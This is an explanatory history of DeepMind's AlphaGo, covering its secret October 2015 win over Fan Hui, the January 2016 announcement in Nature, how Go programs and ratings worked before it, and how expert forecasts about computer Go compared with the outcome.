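# AlphaGo's 2016 announcement and the surprise of Go experts

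## Go, the programs that played it before AlphaGo, and how strength is measured

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the professional Go player Fan Hui five games to none in a closed match. The public learned of it on 27 January 2016, when DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), announced the result in *AlphaGo* and the journal Nature published a paper on the program. Many experts said they had expected such a result to take about ten years longer.

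### The rules, and why chess methods failed

Go originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. The full-size board has 19 by 19 lines, which make 361 intersections. Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty intersection, starting with Black, and stones don't move once placed. A player captures a stone or connected group by filling the last empty point adjacent to it, and the captured stones are removed from the board. A player may not restore the position that stood before the opponent's last move, since otherwise the two players could keep recapturing forever. A player may pass, and the game ends when both do. Under Japanese rules, each side then counts the empty points its stones surround and subtracts the stones it has lost. White adds 6.5 points, called *komi* in Japanese, as compensation for moving second, and the half point prevents a draw. Many games end earlier, by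 resignation.

Computers had surpassed the best human chess players long before AlphaGo. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes the method behind such programs. The program lists every legal move, every reply and every reply to the reply, which produces a branching tree. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches, mostly by adding up the value of the pieces, and cuts off branches that contain obviously bad play. The only other requirement is a fast computer.

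In Go the tree of possible moves grows too quickly. Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had built the Go program Fuego, estimated that a player has roughly 40 possible moves per turn in chess (35 is the other common figure) and more than 250 in Go. Looking four turns ahead means considering about 2.6 million sequences in chess and about 3.9 billion in Go. Go games also last longer.

Scoring a position is an even bigger problem for a Go program. A chess program can start from the fact that a queen is worth more than a pawn, but Go stones are all alike. A stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may stay unclear for a hundred moves. Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Blue, told The New Yorker in 2014 that "all the machinery that was built up for computer chess is pretty useless," a remark the American Go Association reprinted.

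Scoring positions may have been a harder obstacle than the number of them. On the 9-by-9 board that beginners often use, Go has about 10^38 possible positions, fewer than the 10^45 of chess. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues rated the best Go programs of 2014 as only level with the best professionals on that board, while chess programs were well beyond any human. The comparison is only suggestive, because chess programmers had a long head start, but the number of positions cannot fully explain why Go was harder for programs.

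### Ranks, handicap stones and KGS

Beginners at Go start at about 30 kyu and move down to 1 kyu as they improve. The amateur dan ranks come next, rising from 1 dan to 7 dan (1d to 7d). Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan (1p to 9p).

Amateur players use their ranks to set handicaps. The weaker player takes Black and places extra stones before White's first move, and White's compensation falls to half a point or nothing. One amateur rank corresponds to about one stone, so a 3d who gives a 1d two stones should win half the games. Professional ranks are much closer together, at perhaps a quarter or a third of a stone each, so the whole range from 1p to 9p is no more than two or three stones. The strongest 7d amateurs play about as well as some professionals.

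A "one-stone" handicap only removes White's compensation, so it is worth 6.5 points. A full extra move is worth twice that, or 13 points, according to Nordic Go Dojo, a Go school. A four-stone handicap is therefore worth about 45 points (6.5 for the first stone and 13 for each of the other three). Professionals often win or lose by a handful of points, so four stones is a very large head start.

Ranks differ from country to country, and Go programmers usually measured programs by their rank on KGS, an online server that computed ranks from games among people and programs. When Aja Huang of DeepMind told other Go programmers about the match with Fan Hui, one immediately asked whether AlphaGo would play on KGS and guessed that it must be a 9d, the top rank there. A KGS rank reflects the players who use the server, often in fast games, so a 6d there may not equal a 6d in Tokyo.

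### The Elo formula

Elo ratings are finer than ranks. The physicist Arpad Elo devised them for chess, and they turn a difference between two numbers into an expected winning rate. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, then A's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings give E = 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. If A is rated 2,730 and B is rated 2,500, A leads by 230 points. The exponent is then −230/400 = −0.575, and 10^(−0.575) is about 0.266. E is therefore 1/(1 + 0.266), or about 0.79, so A should win roughly 79 games in 100.

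After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is A's predicted score, and K scales the change. With K = 10, A gains 2.1 points for beating B and drops 7.9 for losing. The rating levels off when A's results match the predictions.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. Ratings from two groups that never play each other therefore cannot be compared, which matters when programs have mostly played other programs.

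Elo points do not convert to handicap stones at a fixed rate. The European Go Federation spaces amateur ranks 100 points apart, but its modified formula gives a 1 kyu about a 71% chance of beating a 2 kyu in an even game, while the standard Elo formula gives 64% for the same gap. Strong players also waste less of a small advantage than weak players do, so the same difference in stones brings more wins, and hence more Elo points, at higher ranks.

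### Monte Carlo tree search

Around 2005, a different search method, Monte Carlo tree search, began to replace the chess approach in Go programs. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a survey by Gelly, Schoenauer and other researchers who helped develop the method, credits it with transforming the field after decades in which the classical methods had failed. The French computer scientist Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, named the method.

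The method judges a position without a scoring rule. The program plays the position out to the end many times, with random moves for both sides, and counts how often each side wins. The play in these games is very poor, but a position that favours Black will still usually produce more Black wins.

For example, a program playing Black might have three candidate moves, A, B and C. After ten simulated games, it has won 4 of the 6 that started with A and 1 of the 3 that started with B, and lost the only one that started with C. It then repeats four steps until its time runs out.

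1. **Descent.** The program picks a branch to follow. It wants to spend its effort on good moves, but it must not drop a move after one unlucky game. A common rule adds to each move's winning rate a bonus of √(ln N / n), where N is the number of all simulations so far and n the number for that move. Here A scores 0.67 + 0.62 = 1.29, B scores 0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21 and C scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52. The program follows C, because it has hardly tried it.
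2. **Simulation.** From the position after C it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. **Evaluation and back-propagation.** Say White wins. The record of C becomes 0 in 2, and the total at the root of the tree goes from 5 wins in 10 to 5 in 11. The program forgets the moves of the random game and keeps only the result.
4. **Expansion.** The program adds one new position to the tree, for instance a White reply to C, so that a later descent can go a step deeper.

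In the next round A scores 1.30, B 1.23 and C 1.09, so the program goes back to A. When it is White's turn, the program applies the same rule from White's side, so it also looks for strong replies. Over thousands of rounds the tree grows deep along the promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

When time is up, programs normally play the move with the most wins, not the one with the best winning rate. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that choosing by rate is risky because a rate based on few games is imprecise. A move with 7 wins in 10 games has a rate of 70% with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, while a move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 has a rate of 65% with an error of about 0.15 points.

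By 2014 the better programs had added some knowledge of Go to this basic method. They gave a bonus to every point where the winner of a random game had placed a stone. This shortcut, called rapid action value estimation, lets a program use one simulation to help evaluate many moves. They also made the random games less random by favouring moves that save stones from capture and standard replies to local patterns of 3 points by 3. The method still relied largely on brute force. According to The New Yorker, Crazy Stone ran about 360 million simulated games during one game in 2013. Random simulations are also a poor way to evaluate a fight that depends on one exact sequence of moves, because very few of them will contain that sequence.

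### Where programs stood in mid-2014

On the small board, programs had already beaten professionals on even terms. Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, on 22 August 2009. On the full board, programs still needed handicap stones. The clearest evidence of how many comes from the Densei-sen ("electronic holy war"), an annual event in Japan. The two best programs from the UEC Cup, a computer tournament, each played one game there against a leading professional, with 30 minutes a side and then 30 seconds a move.

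On 21 March 2014 Yoda Norimoto, a 9-dan professional, gave a four-stone handicap to Crazy Stone and then to its rival Zen. Crazy Stone won by 2.5 points, according to the Japanese Go association Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2014* (2014). The program had been 10 points ahead on the board with three minor moves left to play, but it lost 7 of those points by filling in its own territory, according to the game notes in the University of Alberta's *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*. Yoda said afterwards that he was grateful to the program for easing up.

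This results from the search method. It scores each simulated game only as a win or a loss, so a move that guarantees a win by half a point scores the same as one that guarantees a win by ten. A program's margin of victory is therefore a bad guide to how much stronger it was than its opponent.

Zen, which had won the UEC Cup that year, resigned its game against Yoda, though a blog that followed the event, *2nd Densei sen first game* (2014), estimated that it would have lost by only about 1.5 points. The results had been similar the year before. *Densei matches*, a list kept at CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, shows that in 2013 Crazy Stone beat Ishida Yoshio, another 9p, by 2.5 points with a four-stone handicap, and that Zen lost to him with the same handicap.

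That makes two wins and two losses at four stones, about what one would expect if four stones was the right handicap. Four quick games are weak evidence, and Schaeffer and colleagues were a little generous when they wrote that Crazy Stone had "convincingly defeated a top professional" without mentioning Zen's losses. But their conclusion that the program played like a very strong amateur fits the other evidence. If a 1p is two or three stones weaker than a 9p, a program that needs four stones from a 9p is one or two stones weaker than the weakest professionals, which puts it at about 5d or 6d on the amateur scale. Crazy Stone was ranked 6d on KGS in March 2014.

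Hassabis's statement in January 2016 that no program had ever beaten a professional needs two qualifications. Crazy Stone had done it with four extra stones, and Fuego had done it on a small board. Nobody had publicly shown a program that beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.

According to a University of Alberta chronology of AlphaGo, Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. David Silver, who co-wrote the survey of Monte Carlo tree search, joined DeepMind full-time in 2013 to lead its work on reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error). By December 2014, he and others there had published a paper on neural networks that choose Go moves.

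## What DeepMind kept secret, from whom, and for how long

Anyone who followed research on computer Go could have known from December 2014 that DeepMind was working on the game, because Silver and Aja Huang co-wrote a paper that month on networks that choose moves. DeepMind's next paper on Go appeared in Nature thirteen months later. No dated document gives the day work on AlphaGo itself began.

The dates in between are more certain. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) lists all the games against Fan Hui by date, and Nature printed the dates on which it received and accepted the manuscript.

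| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | DeepMind's paper on networks that choose moves | Yes |
| 19 February 2015 | Hassabis talks about Go in Cambridge | Yes |
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo plays Fan Hui in London | No |
| 21 October 2015 | Hassabis hints at a "surprise" about Go in an interview | Probably by 20 November |
| 11 November 2015 | Nature receives the manuscript | No |
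| 20 November 2015 | The technology site Re/code reports a hint from Hassabis | Yes |
| 5 January 2016 | Nature accepts the manuscript | No |
| 27 January 2016 | The paper and the result appear | Yes |

The announcement came 110 days after the last game. Nature received the manuscript 33 days after that game, review and revision took another 55 days, and Nature published the paper 22 days after accepting it.

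### The match in London

DeepMind needed a human opponent to find out how strong its program was. Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's developers, told the University of Toronto that a program's record against other programs may be a poor measure "until you match a computer against a human." By the autumn of 2015 DeepMind believed AlphaGo could beat any Go software on the market, so it invited Fan Hui to its office. Fan, a 2-dan professional from China who lived in Bordeaux, had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015.

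Fan chose the time limits and playing conditions in advance. From Monday to Friday he played a formal game each morning and an informal one each afternoon. In the formal games each side had an hour, then 30 seconds for each move. A player could exceed the 30-second limit twice, but lost the game the third time. The informal games had only the 30-second limit. The games had no handicap and used Chinese rules, which count a player's stones on the board and the points they surround. White received 7.5 points for moving second.

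AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five informal ones. Fan's two wins came on the first and last afternoons. The famous 5–0 leaves out these two defeats, but the two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. Silver and colleagues reported the informal score in the methods section of their paper, while the post that Hassabis and Silver wrote for Google's research blog gave only the 5–0.

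Fan thought he would do better with longer time limits, partly because AlphaGo moved quickly, which left him little time to think during its turns. In the first game he used up his hour and was down to his last 30-second period, while AlphaGo needed about 45 minutes. Yet both of his wins came in the faster games. Ten games are too few to support a firm conclusion. If AlphaGo's two losses had fallen at random among the ten, the probability that both would be in the faster games is 5/10 × 4/9, or about 22%.

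The referee was Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association. Manning explained in his short report, *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, that DeepMind wanted the setting to feel natural, so Fan played on an ordinary wooden board. Huang, a 5-dan amateur, placed AlphaGo's stones and entered Fan's moves into the computer, and another DeepMind employee pressed the clock. Manning later said that playing a machine had not put Fan at a disadvantage. Fan still took the defeats hard. After throwing away a good position in the third game, he was so upset that he went for a walk to compose himself.

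The two accounts of the match differ slightly on the first game. AlphaGo won by 2.5 points according to the Nature paper and by 1.5 according to Manning, who warned that he had not written down every detail at the time. The Nature figure is probably right, because under Chinese rules the two sides' totals normally add up to 361. The difference between them is therefore odd, and subtracting an odd number from 7.5 can give 2.5 but not 1.5.

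### The people outside DeepMind who knew

To test AlphaGo on a professional, DeepMind had to tell some outsiders its secret. Manning was on his way to a tournament on the Isle of Man when Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, phoned to ask whether he was free for the week of 5 October. Manning said yes and asked why. "I can't tell you," Diamond replied. DeepMind then contacted Manning and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement before telling him anything.

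Diamond (2016) published a fuller version of Manning's report in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, in the association's journal. In it, Manning adds that DeepMind wanted a neutral referee, so instead of paying him it agreed to sponsor the 2016 London Open, a Go tournament. He also played AlphaGo during the preliminary discussions and lost by about 17 points. He thought it was clearly of dan strength but was not convinced that it was as good as a professional, because it seemed to make a couple of elementary errors. Although he had signed the agreement and played the program, he expected Fan to win.

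Diamond evidently knew that something was planned, though it is unclear how much DeepMind had told him or when he learned the result. He later said that before the match he had expected a program that could beat the top players to be five to ten years away.

Another outsider was Tanguy Chouard, an editor at Nature. He wrote *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) for the journal during the later match in Seoul. According to its introductory note, he saw AlphaGo defeat a human professional for the first time in 2015. That professional must have been Fan. If Chouard watched the games as they were played, which is the natural reading, a Nature editor was at the match a month before the journal received the manuscript.

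Fan could not discuss the result openly for almost four months. In *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016), an AFP interview from March, he said, "At the beginning of the match, I never imagined I could lose." Nature had already printed his first public comments on 27 January, and Scientific American republished them in *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. He called losing "very hard" and said that AlphaGo was so stable that it seemed like a wall. He did not mention the months of silence. Manning described only his own non-disclosure agreement, but Fan presumably signed one too, since otherwise he could have revealed the result.

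More people learned of the match during the winter. Nature's reviewers had to read the paper, and Silver and colleagues thank seven other readers by name. Two of the paper's twenty authors, John Nham and Ilya Sutskever, worked for Google in California, so people elsewhere in the parent company knew too. By late January, so did Lee Sedol, the South Korean whom DeepMind wanted as its next opponent, and officials of the Korean and international Go federations. Jonathan Schaeffer, the Alberta computer scientist who had assessed the best Go programs in 2014, also knew. Nature published his opinion of AlphaGo's test figures on the day of the announcement, so he must have seen them earlier.

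### The project, the method and the result

In 2015, DeepMind tried to keep secret how far its Go project had come, how the program worked, and, from October, that the program had beaten a professional. It kept some of these secrets much better than others.

News of the project was out eight months before the match. On 20 February 2015, in *Go and AI*, Charles Matthews told an online Go forum about a talk that Hassabis had given in Cambridge the evening before (Matthews, 2015). Matthews had taught Hassabis Go when Hassabis was a student there. He wrote that Hassabis expected Go to be "a solved problem, in Artificial Intelligence terms, by about 2016". DeepMind apparently already had a machine of about Matthews's own level, 3 dan on the British scale, and it had not reached that level by refining the usual techniques.

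Most of the replies were sceptical. One reader offered to bet "a few grand" against the prediction, and another wrote that whoever made such statements about 2016 did not know what he was talking about. The disagreement was partly over the word "solved", which for a mathematician means that perfect play is known. Matthews explained that the wording was his and that he was sure Hassabis had meant the level Deep Blue reached in chess. He added that "the only clear prediction made is of dramatic progress in level."

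This was a good leak. It named the company and the approximate date, and it came from someone who had heard the head of the project speak. But the strength it reported was not alarming, because a British 3 dan is weaker than Crazy Stone and Zen were in 2014. A reader could reasonably conclude that DeepMind was still behind the existing programs. The machine's rate of improvement was the important thing, and readers could not infer it from a single rank on a single day. The report was also second-hand. Matthews had not yet seen the machine play and only hoped to judge it from experience later.

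The forum also came close to working out the method. Within an hour of Matthews's post, a reader linked to DeepMind's paper of December 2014 and guessed that this was the work Hassabis had in mind. Another reader, who had no inside information, described how a network like the one in that paper might suggest candidate moves to a Monte Carlo tree search. He wrote that some people thought this could produce a program of professional strength, but to him it seemed "a bit of a leap of faith". AlphaGo did combine the two in that way. He did not foresee AlphaGo's second network, the value network, which estimates who is winning. DeepMind kept that network, and the details of how everything fitted together, secret until the Nature paper. The design was finished by the first game on 5 October at the latest, so it stayed secret for at least 114 days.

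DeepMind kept the result itself secret much more successfully, although Hassabis hinted at it. On 20 November Mark Bergen of Re/code wrote that Hassabis had "hinted in a video interview that his secretive team has cracked Go", and the British Go Association relayed the passage to its members in *Go is the Game Machines Can't Beat*. The next day a blog post, *Google DeepMind Founder Says AI Machines Have Beat Board Game Go* (pbokelly, 2015), copied the exchange. The interviewer asked whether there might be a surprise about Go. Hassabis smiled and answered, "I can't talk about it yet," but added that he expected "quite a big surprise" in a few months. On 24 November the American Go E-Journal brought the same story to American players in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He's Cracked Go* (2015).

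The remark probably came from an earlier interview, not the one with the Royal Society of London where both reports placed it. *Transcript of Demis Hassabis interview with Dario De Toffoli* (De Toffoli, 2015) records a conversation dated 21 October, twelve days after Fan's last game. When the talk turned to Go, De Toffoli, who knew Hassabis from games tournaments in the 1990s, remarked that "maybe we will have a surprise". "Yes, we will," said Hassabis. "I think in a few months there will be quite a big surprise."

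The two exchanges are so alike that they are most likely the same one. If so, Re/code named the wrong interviewer, and the hint was a month old when it made news. But De Toffoli's rough transcript lacks the words "I can't talk about it yet". He may have left them out, or Hassabis may have given two interviewers nearly the same answer. Either way, Hassabis was hinting at a surprise less than two weeks after the match. De Toffoli raised the possibility himself, so he may have heard something of DeepMind's plans, or guessed.

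Nobody could tell from the hint what the surprise was, since "cracked Go" might have meant a win over a professional, a win over other programs or just a clever new method. The blog copied the story under a title saying that machines had already beaten Go, which was close to the truth but not something Hassabis had said. When the details came out, David Fotland, who had written a Go program, still called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

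### Announcement day

The news came out on Wednesday 27 January 2016, apparently at six in the evening London time. The American Go E-Journal posted its story at 1 p.m. on the American east coast, the same moment, and BBC radio carried the news in its six o'clock bulletin. The timing and the earlier press interviews fit an embargo, under which scientific journals commonly send papers to reporters in advance on condition that they publish nothing before a set hour. The British Go Association's *Computer beats Go professional in a five game whitewash* (2016) reports that Nature had interviewed Manning the week before and that journalists had been talking to Diamond since the start of that week.

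A good deal of information came out at once. Nature published the paper together with a news story, a video, an editorial and a page of reactions. Hassabis announced the result on Google's blog and said that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in Seoul in March for a million-dollar prize. Go players could also download the five formal games and replay them move by move. These games were the best evidence most players had, because without a subscription to Nature they could read only the paper's abstract. The downloads did not include the informal games, two of which Fan had won. The paper shows one position from an informal game but prints only the five formal games in full.

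The British Go Association congratulated DeepMind in a press release, *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which included statements from Manning, Diamond, Lee Sedol and others. Lee Sedol said he had heard that DeepMind's program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger" but was confident of winning "at least this time". Hajin Lee, a Korean professional and the secretary general of the International Go Federation, had already gone through the games and added comments to Manning's report. The association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui* (2016) lists six British national newspapers that had covered the match by the next day.

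The association said that it was "not officially involved" in the match, but it also thanked DeepMind for sponsorship "in recognition of our part in organising this match". Some of its members, including Huang, worked on the DeepMind team. Manning, the independent witness to AlphaGo's win, was thus an officer of a body that received money from DeepMind. These ties give little reason to doubt the result. Manning had expected Fan to win, and he criticised AlphaGo's play where he thought it bad, calling one move in the third game "particularly crass". Fan never disputed the score, and any strong player could check the game records.

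Facebook had a Go program too, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted about it on the same day. "We're getting close," he wrote, adding that in six months his researchers had built a program that could move in a tenth of a second and still play as well as systems that had taken years to build. The American Go E-Journal reported at 1 p.m. that he had posted this "earlier today", so he probably wrote it before DeepMind's news was public. He may have heard what was coming, since reporters had been asking people about AlphaGo all week, or the timing may have been a coincidence; no document shows which.

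### Why DeepMind waited

Hassabis and Silver gave no reason for the wait in their research-blog post, saying only that the match took place behind closed doors. The usual explanation is that DeepMind held the news back for the Nature paper, and the printed dates support it. Nature had the manuscript for 77 of the 110 days. Review took 55 of them, which is quick for a long technical paper, especially over Christmas, and the other 22 fell between acceptance and publication. The 33 days before submission are also easy to explain, because DeepMind had to add the match to the paper.

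DeepMind accepted this timetable when it chose Nature, but it had other ways to publish. It had released its December 2014 Go paper months before the 2015 conference where the paper was due to appear, and it could have announced Fan's defeat in October with a short statement and the game records. Many scientists would consider it bad form to announce a result without explaining it, but readers would have learned of the result within days.

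DeepMind also seems to have chosen Nature before the match. Chouard's presence suggests this, as does Hassabis's remark to De Toffoli on 21 October, three weeks before the journal received the manuscript, that the surprise would come in "a few months". DeepMind had already published its work on Atari video games in Nature that February, as Hassabis reminded De Toffoli in the same conversation. The best-supported reading is that DeepMind planned from the start to reveal the match and the method together in a leading journal, and accepted a delay of some months to do so.

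Publicity as a motive for the delay is an inference. DeepMind clearly prepared the announcement with care, and the delay allowed time to reach an agreement with Lee Sedol, collect statements from Korea and brief the press. News of Fan's defeat also advertised the Seoul match far better in January than it would have in October. But DeepMind could have been making good use of a delay it would have had anyway. No dated document shows it holding back a finished announcement for publicity, and the 22 days between the paper's acceptance and publication left little time to do so.

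The delay also gave DeepMind a competitive advantage. Lee's first game was on 9 March, so he had 42 days to study the records of Fan's games, which showed how AlphaGo had played five months before the match in Seoul. An October announcement would have given him and other professionals much longer to look for weaknesses. It is not known whether anyone at DeepMind thought of this.

Rivalry with Facebook is the weakest of the explanations for DeepMind's secrecy. Facebook had once offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, according to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. By November 2015, Diamond noted, the press had reported that both firms were developing Go programs, and anyone could play against Facebook's on KGS. Such close competition was a good reason to conceal DeepMind's method, but it should have made the company hurry to announce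 its victory. If Facebook had announced a win over a professional first, DeepMind would have lost much of the credit for a win it already had. Zuckerberg's claim that his program was as good as earlier systems suggests that the danger was small, but DeepMind could not have been sure of that in October.

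## What experts had forecast before January 2016

Experts had been guessing for years before January 2016 when a computer would win at Go, but they disagreed about what counted as a win. Most meant beating the best player in the world, while a few meant beating a professional, even a fairly weak one, without a handicap.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in October 2015. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* reports that in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top few players, by four games to one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes that in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, who then ranked first. The fair date for testing a forecast about the best player is therefore 2016 or 2017, even though the announcement that caused the surprise was about the win over Fan.

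Some of the forecasts in the table were published before the announcement, and others are known only because someone recalled them later. Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, reported two of them in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* on 8 March 2016, the day before Lee's first game.

| Forecaster | Field | Date of forecast | Event | Horizon | Recorded before the announcement? | When it happened |
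|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Schaeffer | Other AI researcher | Autumn 2001 | Program of world-championship level | "Many decades" | Yes | After about 15 years |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | Chess programmer | October 2007 | Machine of world-champion level | Within 10 years | Yes | In time |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | Go programmer | 2011 | Superhuman play | 4 years | Yes | 1 to 2 years later than forecast |
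| Rémi Coulom | Go programmer | March 2014, printed in May | Win without a handicap, apparently over a leading professional | "Maybe ten years" | Yes | About 8 years sooner |
| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | Go programmers | July 2014 | Play as good as the best humans' | "Eventually" | Yes | No date to compare |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | 2014 | Win over the world champion | About a decade, if the trend continued | Yes | 7 to 8 years sooner |
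| Michael Bowling | Other AI researcher | Early 2015 | Superhuman play | 5 years at most | No, Brundage reported it afterwards | In time |
| David Levy | Chess master | From 1994 on | World-champion level | About 2035 | No, recalled | 18 to 19 years sooner |
| Jon Diamond | Go player | Before the match with Fan | Win over the top players | At least 5 to 10 years | No, recalled | At least 3 years sooner |
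| Toby Manning | Go player | Before the match with Fan | Professional level | 10 years or so | No, recalled | About 10 years sooner |

### Forecasts already in print

The oldest published forecast is also one of the most pessimistic. Schaeffer (2001) reviewed game-playing programs for AI Magazine and expected "many decades of research and development" before a Go program could play at world-championship level. Most experts then rated the best programs at around 8 kyu, the level of a modest amateur. Schaeffer thought search alone could not produce strong play on such a large board, so programmers would have to write in a great deal of knowledge by hand. The Go programmer David Fotland had identified more than 50 major components that a strong program needed. Few were easy to write, and the weakest would limit the whole program.

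Monte Carlo tree search made much of this reasoning obsolete about five years later. In the same article, Schaeffer had named Monte Carlo simulation and a method of learning from self-play as promising techniques for computer games. He had card games and backgammon in mind, and mentioned neither technique when he discussed Go.

Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, was much more hopeful. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he argued that the intensive search that had worked in chess could produce a machine of world-champion level within ten years. Unlike most of the other forecasters, he published a calculation, and he was organising a student project at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing to test the idea.

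Deep Blue usually looked 12 moves ahead, and Hsu wanted to do the same in Go, where a player has about 200 choices per turn. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard chess technique, stops examining a move as soon as another is clearly better, which reduces the effective number of choices to about its square root. Null-move pruning drops a line if a player would still be well placed after skipping a turn. Hsu estimated that the two together reduce the number of choices to roughly the square root of the square root, which for Go is 200^(1/4), or about 3.8. For chess, with 38 choices and only alpha-beta pruning, the number is √38, or about 6.2. On these figures, a pruned Go tree would grow no faster than the chess tree Deep Blue had searched.

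This left the problem of scoring the positions at the ends of the branches. Hsu thought a program might have to search between 1,000 and 1,000,000 further positions for each one to work out which stones were safe. He expected the extra computing power to come from a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Newer chips would be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, running 480 of them together would multiply the speed by at least another 100, and ten years of chip improvements would multiply it by 100 again.

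Hsu was right about the date, since AlphaGo beat Ke Jie five months before his ten years were up, but he was wrong about the method. Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo also used Monte Carlo tree search, which Hsu had expected to play no significant part in a machine that could beat the best humans. So his success is poor evidence that anyone could have predicted the date by careful reasoning.

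Yamashita used a simpler method. According to Brundage, he extended the trend in Go programs' progress up to 2011 and found that they would pass the best humans in four years. That was a year too early if the match with Lee counts as the crossing point, and two years too early if the match with Ke does. Brundage called the forecast "one year off" before the Lee match began, so he was assuming that AlphaGo would win. He also admitted that programs had improved more slowly after 2011, and that Yamashita would probably have given a later date in early 2015.

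Bostrom also extended a trend, but got a very different result. In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the risks of advanced AI, he noted that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. If this continued, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. But in March 2014 the best programs were about four stones behind a leading professional, so at that rate they would have caught up sooner, in 2018. Bostrom may have sensibly allowed for progress becoming harder near the top, but he made the forecast conditional on the rate staying the same.

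### Coulom's "maybe ten years"

Coulom's forecast became the best known. After Crazy Stone had beaten Yoda Norimoto with four extra stones, Alan Levinovitz, a journalist and scholar of religion, asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said. "But I do not like to make predictions." Levinovitz's article appeared in Wired in May 2014. A blog post of 26 May, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), reproduced the exchange, so the forecast was undoubtedly public long before AlphaGo played Fan.

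Few people knew more about the subject than Coulom, yet his forecast was off by about eight years. He had said "maybe" and that he disliked making predictions, but other people soon repeated the figure without those qualifications.

Levinovitz thought that ten years might be too optimistic. He reported that programmers almost all expected computers to win eventually, while many Go players were less sure. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about Go, called it an open question whether programs would ever win. The cognitive scientist Michael Harré had given the doubters some support when he found that players' moves became more predictable as they improved, until they came close to professional level. The moves then became less predictable, perhaps because professionals were taking more of the whole board into account. If so, a program's rise through the amateur ranks would be a poor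 guide to how quickly it could pass the professionals.

One reader of the blog post predicted that computers would never win. Another thought ten more years should be enough, but said it was hard to tell because Go research had such a small budget. A third, Alex Lamb, asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, but added that this approach would not match the best existing programs. DeepMind later used this combination as part of its work on AlphaGo.

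Schaeffer had also become more hopeful by 2014. In July he and his co-authors wrote that Go programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans, though they conceded that progress had slowed in recent years. They expected programs to reach that level by adding a little knowledge of the game to random simulations. They gave no date, so it is unclear whether AlphaGo came sooner than they expected.

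Some observers made bolder forecasts after DeepMind and a group in Edinburgh published their work on move-choosing networks in December 2014. The Chess Programming Wiki's bibliography lists an MIT Technology Review article from that month with a headline to the effect that neural networks looked set to beat the best human players. Early in 2015 Brundage asked Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling said five years at most. He was right, but the only source for his forecast is Brundage, who recounted the conversation a year later to support an argument.

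### Forecasts recalled afterwards

Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, said in a statement about the match that he had still been expecting it to take "at least 5-10 years" for a program to beat the top players, according to the association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*. Manning, who refereed the match, told Nature that Go players had expected programs to reach professional level but that "the feeling was it was going to take another 10 years or so". His remarks in Scientific American show that he was describing a general mood more than his own forecast.

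These statements need some caution, because nobody can check what Diamond or Manning would have said in September 2015. Both men also held office in an association that DeepMind was sponsoring, and a large surprise made a better story. But people who know how something turned out tend to believe they saw it coming, and these two said they had not. Their recollections are probably honest, though the exact numbers deserve little weight.

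Levy wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* in February 2016 that since 1994 he had been telling "anyone who would listen" that Go programs would reach world-champion level in about 2035. His chess forecasts had been more accurate. In 1968, when he was chess champion of Scotland, he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. He later predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning world chess champion in 1997, and Deep Blue did so that year.

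Levy had expected slow progress because strong Go players could not explain their own judgement to programmers. Players might say that one side's stones had "better shape", but they could not define this or say how much it was worth. AlphaGo avoided the problem by learning from players' moves, without needing explanations. Levy, however, attributed his mistaken forecast to not having allowed for Hassabis deciding to work on Go.

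That explanation also fits several of the other forecasts. The people who had built the best Go programs worked alone or in very small groups. Coulom did not say whether his ten years assumed that this would continue, but it was the natural assumption in March 2014. The blog reader who mentioned small budgets made the assumption explicit. Brundage put DeepMind's team at 15 to 20 people. He also cited Alex Champandard, who recalled that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before the announcement had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Hassabis, who knew how large the effort was, had named 2016 in his Cambridge talk.

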